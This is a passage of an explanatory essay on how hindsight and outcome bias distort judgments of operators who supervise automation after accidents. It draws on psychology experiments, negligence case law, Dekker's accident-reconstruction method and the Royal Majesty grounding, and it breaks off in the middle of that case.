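# Hindsight and outcome bias in judging people who supervise automation after an accident

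## What is being judged when an operator is blamed after an accident

Hindsight bias and outcome bias are errors people make when they judge a past decision whose outcome they already know. Hindsight bias is judging an event to have been more likely, or more foreseeable, than it seemed beforehand. Outcome bias is rating the same decision, made on the same information, as worse when it turned out badly. Both matter when an automated system fails and somebody dies, because attention then turns to the operator, who was supervising the system and was supposed to step in. The operator may be a pilot flying on autopilot, a safety driver in a self-driving car, a control-room worker, or a doctor checking an AI reading of a scan. Investigators, courts, employers and the public all judge the operator with knowledge of the outcome, which the operator did not have.

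### The operator's task

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that supervising a machine is often harder than doing the work by hand, although it looks easier. She divided the operator's job in industrial plants and on flight decks into checking that the automatic system works and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it doesn't.

Even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Operators also watch less closely when the automation has performed well for a long time. The automation can hide a growing fault by correcting for it, so that no trend shows on the display until the process is beyond control.

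Taking over from the automation is no easier. Bainbridge, who called the job of supervising automation "very boring but very responsible", noted that workers who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm gets no such time and must act on minimal information, with manual skills that have faded from disuse, when something is already wrong.

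These problems have outlasted the equipment she described. Strauch (2017), who had retired from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, judged them still unresolved in *Ironies of Automation*, a retrospective that borrows her title. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) collects later evidence that people in monitoring roles detect failures later, need time to reconstruct what the system is doing, and pay less attention as the system grows more reliable. People can also miss defects when they are actively checking for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents at work. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied considerably. The sample is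 small, but it illustrates how an operator can make a sincere effort to check a system and still be wrong, and how someone judging the operator later could easily mistake that error for carelessness.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks the operator's task into steps and treats monitoring as signal detection, in which the operator gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. The relevant cue has to be available in time, and the operator has to notice it and read it correctly. The operator then needs the authority and skill to act, and some action that can still help. Whichever step fails, an outside observer sees only that the operator did not intervene. The paper also warns of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

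### Who judges, and what each must decide

Safety investigators look for causes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (2021) tries to establish the probable cause of an accident and recommends ways to prevent another. Under its rules, it does not investigate to determine "the rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity". Air accident investigators elsewhere work under a similar limit, set by an annex to the main treaty on civil aviation. According to *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, they treat this limit as a mantra.

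Prosecutors and civil courts do judge fault. A prosecutor decides whether to charge the operator with a crime, which the state must then prove beyond reasonable doubt. A civil jury, or in many countries a judge sitting alone, decides on the balance of probabilities whether the operator was negligent, that is, failed to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. Most claims never reach that decision. *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence* (Hugh and Dekker, 2009) reports that more than 90% of negligence claims against Australian doctors end in a settlement or a withdrawal. Claims handlers, lawyers and the experts they hire therefore judge doctors' conduct more often than courts do, and they also know the outcome.

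An employer decides whether to discipline an operator. In aviation, the European Union (2014) defines a "just culture" as one in which front-line staff are not punished for acts "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence and wilful violations are not tolerated. Airlines, airports and staff unions added in the *European Corporate Just Culture Declaration*, which has no legal force, that organisations should base their assessment of an individual on whether the conduct matched the person's experience and training, "and not on the outcome of an event".

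The public decides whom to blame without a procedure that specifies which questions to consider. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe the usual pattern as second-guessing, in which people use what they know now to judge someone who knew less at the time. In their example, a manager hires an employee who does not work out, and the manager's superiors then discover "warning signs" that they think the manager should have noticed.

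An investigator looking for causes should use everything that came to light after the accident, but someone deciding negligence or discipline should leave much of it out. It is a mistake to treat a finding about cause as a finding of fault. "The operator dismissed the alert, and the explosion followed" can be a correct statement of cause without establishing whether a reasonable person would also have dismissed the alert.

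### How the two biases differ

Writers often treat the two biases as one. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) distinguish them in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, using the example of a risky operation that kills the patient. Hindsight bias affects what people believe about the world, so they exaggerate how foreseeable the death was. Outcome bias affects how they evaluate the surgeon, so they think less of the decision to operate or of the surgeon's competence.

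Hindsight bias can lead to outcome bias, since a person who thinks a patient's death was likely will naturally think the decision to operate was bad. But outcome bias can also occur without hindsight bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told their subjects the odds, for instance that 8% of patients die from the operation, and the subjects still rated the decision lower when the patient died. Blank and colleagues found both effects outside the laboratory when they asked 282 people in Britain and Germany to look back on the choice of London for the 2012 Games. People's ratings of the choice were separately related to how successful they thought the Games had been and how foreseeable they found that result. These are correlations from a single survey, and Blank and colleagues expect the relation to vary from case to case.

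Hindsight bias and outcome bias are separate problems, so giving a jury the true probability of the accident may not ensure a fair verdict. It would correct the hindsight bias, but the outcome could still influence how jurors judge the operator's decision.

Operators are subject to outcome bias too. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people did a memory task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. When the aid gave bad advice, people lost more trust in it if their own final answer was also wrong.

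### One alert, two endings

In an invented case, a control-room operator at a chemical plant receives an alert that pressure in a pipe is rising. The operator knows that alerts of this kind have been false 98 times in 100, and dismisses it. The case has two versions, in which the operator sees, knows and does exactly the same things. In one, the alert is false and the shift ends quietly, while in the other it is real, the pipe bursts and a colleague dies.

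After hearing about the death, a judge with hindsight bias thinks the alert must have had, say, a 25% chance of being real. A judge with outcome bias accepts that the chance was 2% but still thinks the dismissal was worse in the version where someone died. Neither judge has learned anything about the quality of the decision, because the chance of a real fault was 2% in both versions.

The operator may still have been wrong to skip the check, depending on how long a check takes. Fifty such alerts contain, on average, one real fault. If each check takes twenty minutes, checking all fifty takes 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, which leaves the operator little time for the rest of the plant. If each check takes ten seconds, checking all fifty takes a little over eight minutes, and skipping a check is hard to defend when a life is at stake. A judge may well conclude that the operator was careless,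 but that conclusion applies to the quiet night too.

Baron and Hershey argue that the outcome adds nothing when the judge has all the information the decision maker had, but can be a clue to any information the judge lacks. Suppose no record survives of whether an operator looked at the pressure reading before dismissing an alert that preceded a death. Suppose also that one operator in ten dismisses such alerts without looking, and that the other nine look and catch half of the real faults. If 100 operators face a real alert, ten dismiss it without looking, 45 look and catch the fault, and 45 look but dismiss it in good faith. Ten of the 55 dismissals are therefore careless, or about 18%, compared with 10% when the alert is false. The death nearly doubles the probability that the operator didn't look, but the odds are still more than four to one that the operator did. A log showing that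 the operator looked would remove the suspicion altogether, despite the death.

The death may also be evidence about the risk. If the figure of 98 in 100 came from only 100 alerts, one more real fault raises the estimated chance that an alert is real from 2% to about 3%. If it came from 10,000, the estimate hardly changes. Baron and Hershey make the same point with cards: you can learn what is in an unknown deck by drawing from it, but you already know what is in an ordinary one. The plant's managers may want to redesign the alarm because of this evidence, but the operator could not have acted on it, because it did not exist until after the decision.

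People who judge real accidents also never see the version in which nothing went wrong. As Baron and Hershey remark, we don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turn out well. A case file contains the one alert that was real and, unless somebody looks for them, none of the 49 similar alerts that the operator was right to dismiss.

### The before-the-event standard

In negligence law, courts judge conduct by what a person knew, or could have known, when acting (lawyers say "ex ante"). The American Law Institute builds this rule into the definition of negligence in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US accident law. *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009) explains that the definition adapts a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a person should take a precaution when B < P × L, meaning that its burden (B)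 is smaller than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of that harm (L). The *Restatement* puts "foreseeable" in front of both likelihood and severity. The jury must therefore decide how the risk would have looked to a reasonable person at the time, rather than how much precaution the true risk justified in hindsight.

Zipursky notes that a person can be negligent without having thought of the risk, if a reasonable person would have thought of it, and that reasonable care sometimes includes finding out how large the risk is. An operator who never looked at the pressure reading is therefore not excused just because they didn't know what it showed.

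The High Court of Australia applied this rule in *Vairy v Wyong Shire Council* (2005), the appeal of a man who had dived off a rock platform at a popular beach, struck the sea bed and lost the use of his limbs. He argued that the local council should have put up a warning sign. A sign would have cost very little, and the council knew that another diver had been seriously injured at the same spot. In hindsight, the case for a sign looks overwhelming. Justice Hayne held that a court must instead weigh the risk by "looking forward from a time before the occurrence of the injury". Justice Gummow listed the hazards to be considered from that earlier time, including sharks, currents, sandbars and the same danger of diving into shallow water along the whole coastline. Requiring a warning at this spot would raise the question of why the council did not owe one at every other point along the shore.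 The diver lost his appeal. In *Roads and Traffic Authority of NSW v Dederer* (2007), another diving case, the same court again assessed breach prospectively and distinguished taking reasonable care from preventing harm.

Yet the trial judge in *Vairy* had found the council negligent, and one of the three judges in the first appeal agreed with her. Stating the rule does not settle how to apply it, and knowing the outcome makes it harder to apply well. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who first demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975, observed that people absorb an outcome into their understanding of events so quickly that they don't notice it has changed their minds. A judge who sincerely sets the outcome aside may therefore still be using it. Knowing the outcome also affects which facts seem to matter. Hugh and Dekker quote a radiologist whose only question, whenever a lawyer sends X-rays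 for review, is "what was missed on these films?" The doctor who first read the films had no reason to suppose there was anything to miss. The term "reasonable care" is also vague enough that an impression the reviewer cannot trace to its source can influence the judgment.

Hugh and Dekker conclude that these biases invariably affect findings of medical negligence. That is a strong claim, and Hugh had a professional tie to a company that insures doctors. People who study or judge such cases divide into three broad camps:

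- Knowledge of the outcome distorts judgments of fault, so that people condemn conduct they would have accepted had they judged it beforehand.
- An operator's conduct has to be explained from what the operator knew, noticed and was trying to do at the time, because people generally do what makes sense to them in the situation they are in.
- An outcome is legitimate evidence about the conduct and the risk, and an operator who takes on the job of stepping in remains answerable for failing to do it.

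## The view that knowing the outcome distorts judgments of fault

People who hold that knowing the outcome distorts judgments of fault rely mainly on three sets of experiments. Fischhoff published the first in 1975, and Baron and Hershey published the second in 1988. In the third, published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found that knowing the outcome can also change a verdict of negligence.

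### Fischhoff's experiments with invented endings

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave Israeli students a description of about 150 words of an event they were unlikely to know. One passage concerned a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some of its facts favored the British and others favored the Gurkhas. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raids, while the British officers became cautious only after several defeats. The foresight group read the passage and estimated the probability of four possible endings, with the estimates adding up to 100%. Four hindsight groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that said which ending had really happened, but this sentence was false for three of the groups.

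| Ending | Probability given by students who read no ending | Probability given by students who read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff asked for probabilities "in the light of the information appearing in the passage", which was the same for everyone. Yet the figures in the last column add up to 171%, when the probabilities of four alternative endings should total no more than 100%.

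He repeated the procedure with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two patients in psychotherapy, and ran two of the four events again with different students. In all 24 comparisons, the students who read an ending gave it a higher probability than the foresight group did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The odds students gave an ending about doubled when they believed it had happened, and the increase was larger for endings that had seemed less likely beforehand.

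Doubling the odds of a rare event can change a judgment of fault even though the event remains unlikely. In the earlier example of the pressure alert, it would raise the chance of a real fault from 2% to about 4%. (This is a rough extrapolation, since the foresight groups gave each of Fischhoff's endings at least a 6% chance.) Under Learned Hand's formula, doubling the probability of harm also doubles the burden that a reasonable person should have accepted to prevent it, so a check that was too burdensome to require at 2% may seem obligatory at 4%.

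The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. The fact that the British officers learned caution late received an average rating of 5.78 from those who read of a British victory, 4.11 from those who read of a Gurkha victory and 4.28 from those who read no ending. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who wrote about the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." An alert from a pipe that later burst stands out in the log in the same way, but the operator saw it as one more alert of a kind that was nearly always false.

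Fischhoff used the term "creeping determinism" for the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been more or less inevitable. He distinguished it from philosophical determinism, the conscious belief that whatever happens has to happen. Only about 2% of the students who read an ending gave it a probability of 100%. Most still thought that things could have gone otherwise, but they considered this less likely than the foresight group did.

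Fischhoff admitted that it is hard to say whether the change of mind was a mistake, because nobody knows the true probability of a unique war. Someone who had seen the Gurkhas win two of four identical wars would be right to raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances after they won a fifth. Fischhoff's students might also have learned something from the outcome about how colonial wars went.

His next two experiments largely avoid this difficulty, because their question had an answer he could check. Fischhoff gave 80 students an ending and told them to answer as they would have without it. If they could, their answers would match those of the foresight group. On average they gave the ending 9.2 points more than the foresight group had, which was not reliably less than the 10.8 points he found when nobody told students to ignore it. They also believed they would have seen the importance of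 the same facts. Fischhoff concluded that they either did not notice how the ending had changed their judgment or could not undo the change.

Another 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. This guessing task comes closest to a juror's task in a negligence case.

People also misremember their own expectations. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered them as higher than they had been for events they thought had happened, and lower for events they thought had not. An operator who testifies honestly about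 what they expected before an accident may misremember in the same way.

Attempts to replicate the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one success and two failures. But Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers that discuss hindsight bias, so the case for it does not depend on those experiments.

### Baron and Hershey's doctors and card players

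Fischhoff's students judged probabilities, and none of them judged anybody's conduct. Baron and Hershey had people rate decisions whose odds they already knew.

In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The decision to perform the heart operation with the 8% death rate averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. The average thus fell from close to "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too" to about no better than the alternative, which is still well short of condemnation. Over all seven pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 of a point higher when the decision succeeded. In nearly half the comparisons, the student gave both versions the same rating, often because they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations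 of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated this experiment with 692 people and again found an effect of outcomes.

Baron and Hershey then asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure. As a group, the seven had still given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. Four of the eight were confident that they had ignored the outcome, but all four had favoured the decisions that turned out well.

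Eight people are too few to settle much, so in a later experiment Baron and Hershey asked all 29 students whether the outcome should count. The instructions said that the doctor who made the decision did not perform the operation and had no information the students lacked. Baron and Hershey discarded the ratings of anyone who thought the outcome should count. Among the rest, who rejected that principle, good outcomes still had a small effect, raising ratings by 2.9 points on a 60-point scale.

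One of their cases resembles an operator's decision to skip a check. A woman has a 5% chance of a cancer, and she and her doctor agree to treat it at once only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm for 20% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 such women, 40 would test positive and have cancer, while 190 would test positive without having it. Even a positive result would therefore raise the chance to only about 17%, which is too low to change the treatment, so the doctor is right to skip the test. In one experiment, students nonetheless rated this decision −1.0 out of a possible 30 when the woman turned out to be healthy, and −9.3 when she turned out to have cancer. In the later experiment, students disliked the omission almost equally after either outcome (−10.5 against −11.0), so this case alone is weak evidence of outcome bias.

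A gambling experiment separated good decisions from good luck more sharply. Another student would choose between two decks of cards, and a red card would win $20 for both that student and the person judging them. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. The student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. If the first card was black, switching made sense because the card suggested that the unknown deck had fewer reds. If the first card was red, switching meant leaving a deck that looked promising. A student who lost on the first draw had therefore made a better second choice than one who won.

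The people judging took the opposite view. Of the 29 who read that the student won both draws, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the student lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Each person read only one version, so nobody could have copied an earlier answer or guessed the purpose by comparing the two.

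### Kamin and Rachlinski's flood

Rating a decision lower is different from reaching a verdict against the person who made it. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people in a mock trial to apply the legal formula.

The experiment drew on a 1959 accident on the Buffalo River, which Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* recounts. Two drifting ships hit a drawbridge that its tenders had not raised in time, and ice piled up behind them, flooding the land for miles. In the experiment, the city of Duluth has to decide whether to take the precaution of employing a bridge operator through the winter, when the river is usually frozen and no ships pass. The operator would be paid to watch the weather and raise the bridge in the rare event that a flood threatened.

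Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates took part. Each listened to a half-hour recording with slides, in one of two settings:

- In the hearing, a planning committee was still deciding whether to hire the operator. The 25 students in this foresight condition had to say whether it should.
- In the trial, the city had decided against it. During the first winter a barge lodged under the bridge, ice built up behind it, and the river flooded a bakery, whose owner sued. The 51 students in this hindsight condition had to say whether the city was liable.

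The same actors gave practically the same testimony at the hearing and the trial. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring the operator was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. Students who thought the chance was higher than that had to recommend the operator at the hearing or find the city liable at the trial. The judge told students at the trial to rely only on the information available when the city made its decision, "not as of now".

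The evidence was far from conclusive. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years (about 8%), but had never risen as high as the bridge. A retired dock inspector remembered boats breaking loose in winter four or five times in 40 years, while the current inspector had seen none in ten.

At the hearing, before the outcome was known, six of the 25 students (24%) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, after it was known, 29 of the 51 (57%) found the city negligent for not having done so and held it liable.

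Students at the trial also put the chance of a flood higher. Kamin and Rachlinski report separate average estimates for students on each side of the decision, which combine to about 9% at the hearing and 13% at the trial. This four-point shift turned a minority into a majority because it crossed the 10% line. If the evidence had pointed to 1% or 40%, the same shift would hardly have changed the result. Knowledge of the outcome is therefore most dangerous to a defendant in a close case, and cases that nobody settles or drops are often close.

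The experiment leaves some doubt about how the flood influenced the verdict. Average estimates were nearly the same among students who wanted the operator and those who held the city liable (16% and 18%), and were 7% in both conditions among those who decided the other way. Students may have decided first and then picked an estimate above or below 10% to match. In that case the flood could have affected them through sympathy for the bakery or outcome bias, rather than by making floods seem more foreseeable. Planning a budget is also a different task from assigning blame. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that this would make no difference to the defendant, who is held liable either way. It does matter for a remedy, because correcting jurors' estimates would not help if they made those estimates after reaching a verdict.

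They also note that people judging in foresight may be the ones who err, by underestimating dangers that have not yet materialised. The experiment cannot rule this out, since nobody knows the true chance of a flood at an imaginary bridge. But the law is supposed to judge defendants by what looked reasonable beforehand, and measured against that standard, the judgments at trial were harsher.

About half of the students at the trial heard an additional warning. The judge told them at the start to consider how events could have turned out differently. The defence lawyer asked them to imagine that no flood had occurred, and to think of an operator sitting in a booth all winter for nothing. At the end, the judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the accident might have happened differently or not at all. Of the students who heard the warning,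 56.0% held the city liable, compared with 57.7% of those who did not.

The experiment showed no sign of a benefit, though with about 25 people in each group it could have missed a modest one. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that students missed the instruction or did not follow it. In the laboratory studies where considering other outcomes had worked, people had to state their reasons, and telling them to think of some was not enough.

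### How the distortion might arise

Roese and Vohs attribute hindsight bias to several processes, most of which usually help people learn. Their evidence includes studies of elections, sport, investments and medical diagnosis, so applying their account to judgments of an operator who dismissed a real alert requires some inference.

When people learn something new, their memories that fit it grow stronger, while the rest stay inactive. In one study, participants read about a romantic encounter that, in one version, ended in rape. A week later, those who had read that version misremembered details of the evening in ways that matched the ending. A control-room worker who gives a statement a week after an explosion might likewise recall that the pressure had looked odd all evening, and forget how often it had looked odd on other evenings without an accident.

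People also try to make sense of what happened, and the better the story, the more inevitable its ending seems. It is easy to tell a story in which the alert sounded, the operator dismissed it and the pipe burst, but that story leaves out the previous month's false alerts. Before an event, people can appreciate that many causes might combine to produce many outcomes, but afterward they concentrate on the outcome that occurred and the few causes that led to it. They often stop at the first plausible cause, which tends to be something a person did deliberately. A reviewer may therefore settle on the operator's dismissal without asking why the plant had an alarm that was wrong 98 times in 100. Surprise at an accident can increase the bias once people find an explanation that resolves it, and investigations are meant to find such explanations.

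Fischhoff compared this kind of backward reasoning to solving a maze from the exit, where the path is easy to trace and the wrong turns that would trap someone starting at the entrance are hard to notice.

People take the ease of explaining an outcome as a sign that it was likely, which can mislead them. People who had to give two explanations for an outcome thought it more foreseeable than people who had to give ten, because two come to mind more easily. The effect disappeared when the experimenters let them blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. Clear pictures may produce the same false confidence. In an experiment on road accidents by Roese and colleagues, a computer animation more than doubled the hindsight bias compared with text and a diagram. A courtroom replay of the operator's screen that enlarged the relevant reading and left out the other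 displays would make the fault very easy to see, although the operator never saw the screen that way.

The wish for an orderly world, by contrast, gives people a reason to prefer one conclusion. Roese and Vohs describe the belief that chance decides many outcomes as threatening, and report more hindsight bias among people with a stronger need for control. After a colleague's death, workers can feel safer if they attribute it to a careless person, whom the plant can dismiss, than if they attribute it to a one-in-fifty risk that the next shift also faces. Self-esteem can either increase or reduce hindsight bias. People who were in control when something went wrong tend to say that they could not have seen it coming, whereas bystanders tend to say that they knew it would happen. An operator and a manager can therefore honestly disagree about how obvious an alert was.

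Hindsight may also distort judgments of how quickly an operator should have reacted. In an experiment by Fessel, Epstude and Roese, participants watched events unfold and kept estimating how likely a particular ending was. When they later tried to reproduce their estimates, they remembered accurately how their confidence had grown but placed each increase too early. Similarly, someone reviewing a 40-second emergency might conclude that the danger was plain at second 10, when a person living through it would have recognised it at second 20.

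None of these accounts is complete. Baron and Hershey tested the idea that a death draws attention to the arguments against a decision. They found support for it when a doctor had decided to operate, but not when the patient had made the same choice. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, add that the way people interpret the experimenter's question contributes to hindsight bias.

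### What the view asks of courts

Supporters of this view accept the before-the-event standard, but they object that courts expect people to apply it simply because they are told to. The students in the imaginary Duluth case were given the correct rule and the exact threshold, yet knowing the outcome still distorted their judgments.

The error also does harm beyond the unfairness to one defendant. Economists who defend negligence law argue that it encourages people to take the right amount of care, assuming that courts err randomly in both directions. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that hindsight biases courts toward finding fault, so potential defendants will spend more on precautions than the risk justifies. For an operator, that could mean investigating every alert, however long each check takes.

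What courts should do about the bias is less clear. The American Law Institute, in a passage of its *Restatement* that Roese and Vohs quote, wants courts to be aware that the bias distorts judgments. It also notes that some scholars consider the distortion tolerable, or at least not bad enough to justify wholesale reform. Baron and Hershey suggest analysing a decision again from the decision maker's point of view at the time. Kamin and Rachlinski mention verdict forms that would require jurors to write down other ways events could have gone, and split trials in which the jury decides on negligence before it learns what happened. Keeping the outcome from jurors is a long-standing aim, according to the essay *Hindsight Evidence*, which opposes it. It is also hard to achieve, because jurors know that people don't sue unless something went wrong. Temple Law, writing from the claimant's side,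 objects that lawyers would have to describe the night of the Buffalo accident without mentioning the ships or the ice.

Fischhoff returned to the subject in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), which lists court judgments and safety engineering among the practical problems that other disciplines have linked to hindsight bias. He argues that the bias makes people unduly harsh on themselves and others, and that it hides how often the past surprised them, which leaves them overconfident about the future. He reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, which is consistent with what happened to the jurors in Duluth, but says that helping people to reconstruct how things looked at the time "might help".

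## The view that an operator's actions must be explained from what the operator knew

Fischhoff thought that reconstructing how things looked at the time might help people. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with the equipment and organisations around them, have for decades urged accident investigators to do this, mainly to prevent the next accident. An investigator who concludes that an operator should have noticed an alert has not found out why the operator missed it, and the next operator may miss it for the same reason.

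### "Human error" as a label

In 1796 the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant, Kinnebrook, because Kinnebrook's observations did not match his own. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, use the case to show that such a judgment can overlook how hard the task was. The astronomer Bessel later compared observers and found that they differed widely. The method of the day required them to combine what they heard from a pendulum clock with what they saw against the hairlines of a telescope. Dismissing Kinnebrook did not make this easier, and astronomers made progress by changing their instruments and methods.

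Military investigators made a similar judgment in the 1940s when they attributed a series of crashes to pilot error. They reasoned that the aircraft was flyable, other pilots flew it successfully, and the instruments had displayed the right information. But in 1947 the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones found that pilots fairly often misread instruments or operated the wrong control, particularly when busy, and that cockpit design made certain mistakes likely. These mistakes often did no harm, because the pilot caught them or nothing else went wrong at the same time. Better displays and controls changed how pilots performed.

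Woods and Cook conclude that "human error" can mean either whatever led someone to act as they did, which is a subject for research, or a label that people attach to an act after it has turned out badly. People looking for causes tend to stop at the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently, and the label makes stopping there seem satisfactory.

Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, contrasts an "old view", in which unreliable people cause accidents in otherwise safe systems, with a "new view", in which human error is a symptom of trouble deeper in the system. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the new view to AI, arguing that reducing operator errors requires changing the environment in which operators work.

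### Local rationality

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people decide with limited information, time and mental capacity, so they cannot weigh every alternative. He called this bounded rationality. Woods and Cook combine it with the computer scientist Allen Newell's principle that people use what they know to pursue their goals. The result is local rationality, the idea that people do what makes sense to them given their goals, knowledge and focus of attention at the time. An act can be rational in this sense and still be a mistake or break a rule.

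Woods and Cook group the limits on operators into knowledge, attention and goals, and argue that reviewers who know the outcome tend to overlook all three. People do not always recall what they know. An operator who can explain in training how a sensor fails may not think of it during an alarm, but a reviewer assumes that someone who once showed this knowledge could recall it throughout the accident.

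Operators have to shift their attention between many signals. They can also become fixated, forming a reasonable first assessment from partial information and then failing to revise it as contrary evidence arrives. A reviewer who can point to the crucial reading on a display is baffled that anyone missed it, and may decide that the operator wasn't trying hard enough. Operators also pursue several goals at once, such as keeping a plant running and keeping it safe, and after an accident everyone knows which goal should have come first.

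Woods and Cook use "hindsight bias" for all of this, which is broader than the psychologists' definition. The experiments support part of their account. Knowing the outcome changed which facts the students Fischhoff tested thought relevant, but none of them was investigating an accident.

### Habits that distort an investigation

Dekker describes several habits that make investigators more certain than the evidence allows. His quotations from accident reports show that professional investigators have these habits, but he does not count how often they occur.

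Investigators sometimes pick out evidence that fits the outcome they already know. In December 1995 an American Airlines flight that had left Miami almost two hours late hit a mountain near Cali in Colombia. Colombian investigators attributed the crew's errors partly to haste. They cited the captain's request to keep the speed up during the descent and, ten minutes later, the first officer's remark that they would "have to scramble to get down". Dekker objects that the investigators gathered their evidence of haste from more than half an hour of flight, that each remark had its own reasons, and that much else happened in between. Haste is an easy way to connect a late departure to a crash, and an investigator who searches a long recording for signs of it will probably find some.

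Another habit is to list what people could or should have done. After an airliner crashed in a windstorm at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994, US investigators wrote that the plane could have escaped if the crew had held the nose 15 degrees up, set a particular thrust and retracted the landing gear on schedule. Dekker accepts that such statements can help prevent future accidents, but they do not explain why the crew acted differently.

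A series of these statements also makes a tangled situation look like a sequence of clear choices in which the crew chose wrongly each time. Dekker argues that people in the situation seldom see any such choices. An operator whom an investigator describes as deciding to continue may not have made a decision at all, because everything the operator saw seemed to confirm that things were going as expected. For the control-room operator, dismissing the pressure alert was one routine action among many, not a choice between a quiet shift and a burst pipe.

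Investigators also compare what people did with a procedure they find afterwards. The Colombian report observed that one of the Cali pilots made a computer entry without first verifying it and getting the other pilot's approval, which procedures required. Dekker replies that actual work almost always differs from written rules in some way, including on flights that land safely. A broken rule therefore explains little unless crews break it less often on uneventful flights, which investigators may not have checked.

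After the Cali accident, Boeing listed the displays that would have shown the crew that their aircraft was turning the wrong way. Dekker distinguishes data that was physically available from data that someone could realistically have observed, given their other tasks and what they expected to see. He adds that when investigators have no specific rule or display to cite against a crew, they can always appeal to "good airmanship".

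### Reconstructing the situation in five steps

Dekker proposes that investigators work forward through the events in five steps:

1. Set out what happened in order, in the language of the people doing the work. "He reduced the radar range to six miles" belongs here, but "he lost situation awareness" does not. Note when people changed what they were doing, when they acted on the system, and when the system changed by itself.
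2. Divide a long sequence into episodes. Since every event has earlier causes, explain why the account starts where it does.
3. Find out how the world looked during each episode: what the system was doing and what information it presented.
4. Work out what people were trying to do, what they knew and what they were attending to. These determine which of the available data they were likely to observe.
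5. Describe the same events again in psychological terms, and link each term to evidence from the first step. Investigators can then compare the accident with others in different industries.

The order matters because an analyst who jumps from "he misjudged the distance" to "he lost situation awareness" leaves others nothing to check. Dekker concedes that even a careful reconstruction "remains a fictional story", an approximation that new evidence may overturn.

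### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next day it ran onto a shoal ten nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), contains enough detail to follow Dekker's steps.

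The navigator tested the equipment before departure and found it in "perfect" condition. At about 12:30 he compared the positions from the ship's two receivers, GPS (which uses satellites) and Loran-C (which uses radio stations on land), and they agreed to within about a mile. This was a proper check, and nothing was wrong yet. The cable to the GPS antenna began to separate at 12:52, and by 13:12 the receiver had permanently lost the satellite signal.

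The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, and ignores sideways drift from wind and current. It gave a one-second chirp and displayed the letters "DR" and "SOL" in small characters. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder alarm. The receiver kept sending positions to the autopilot and marked them as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check for that mark.

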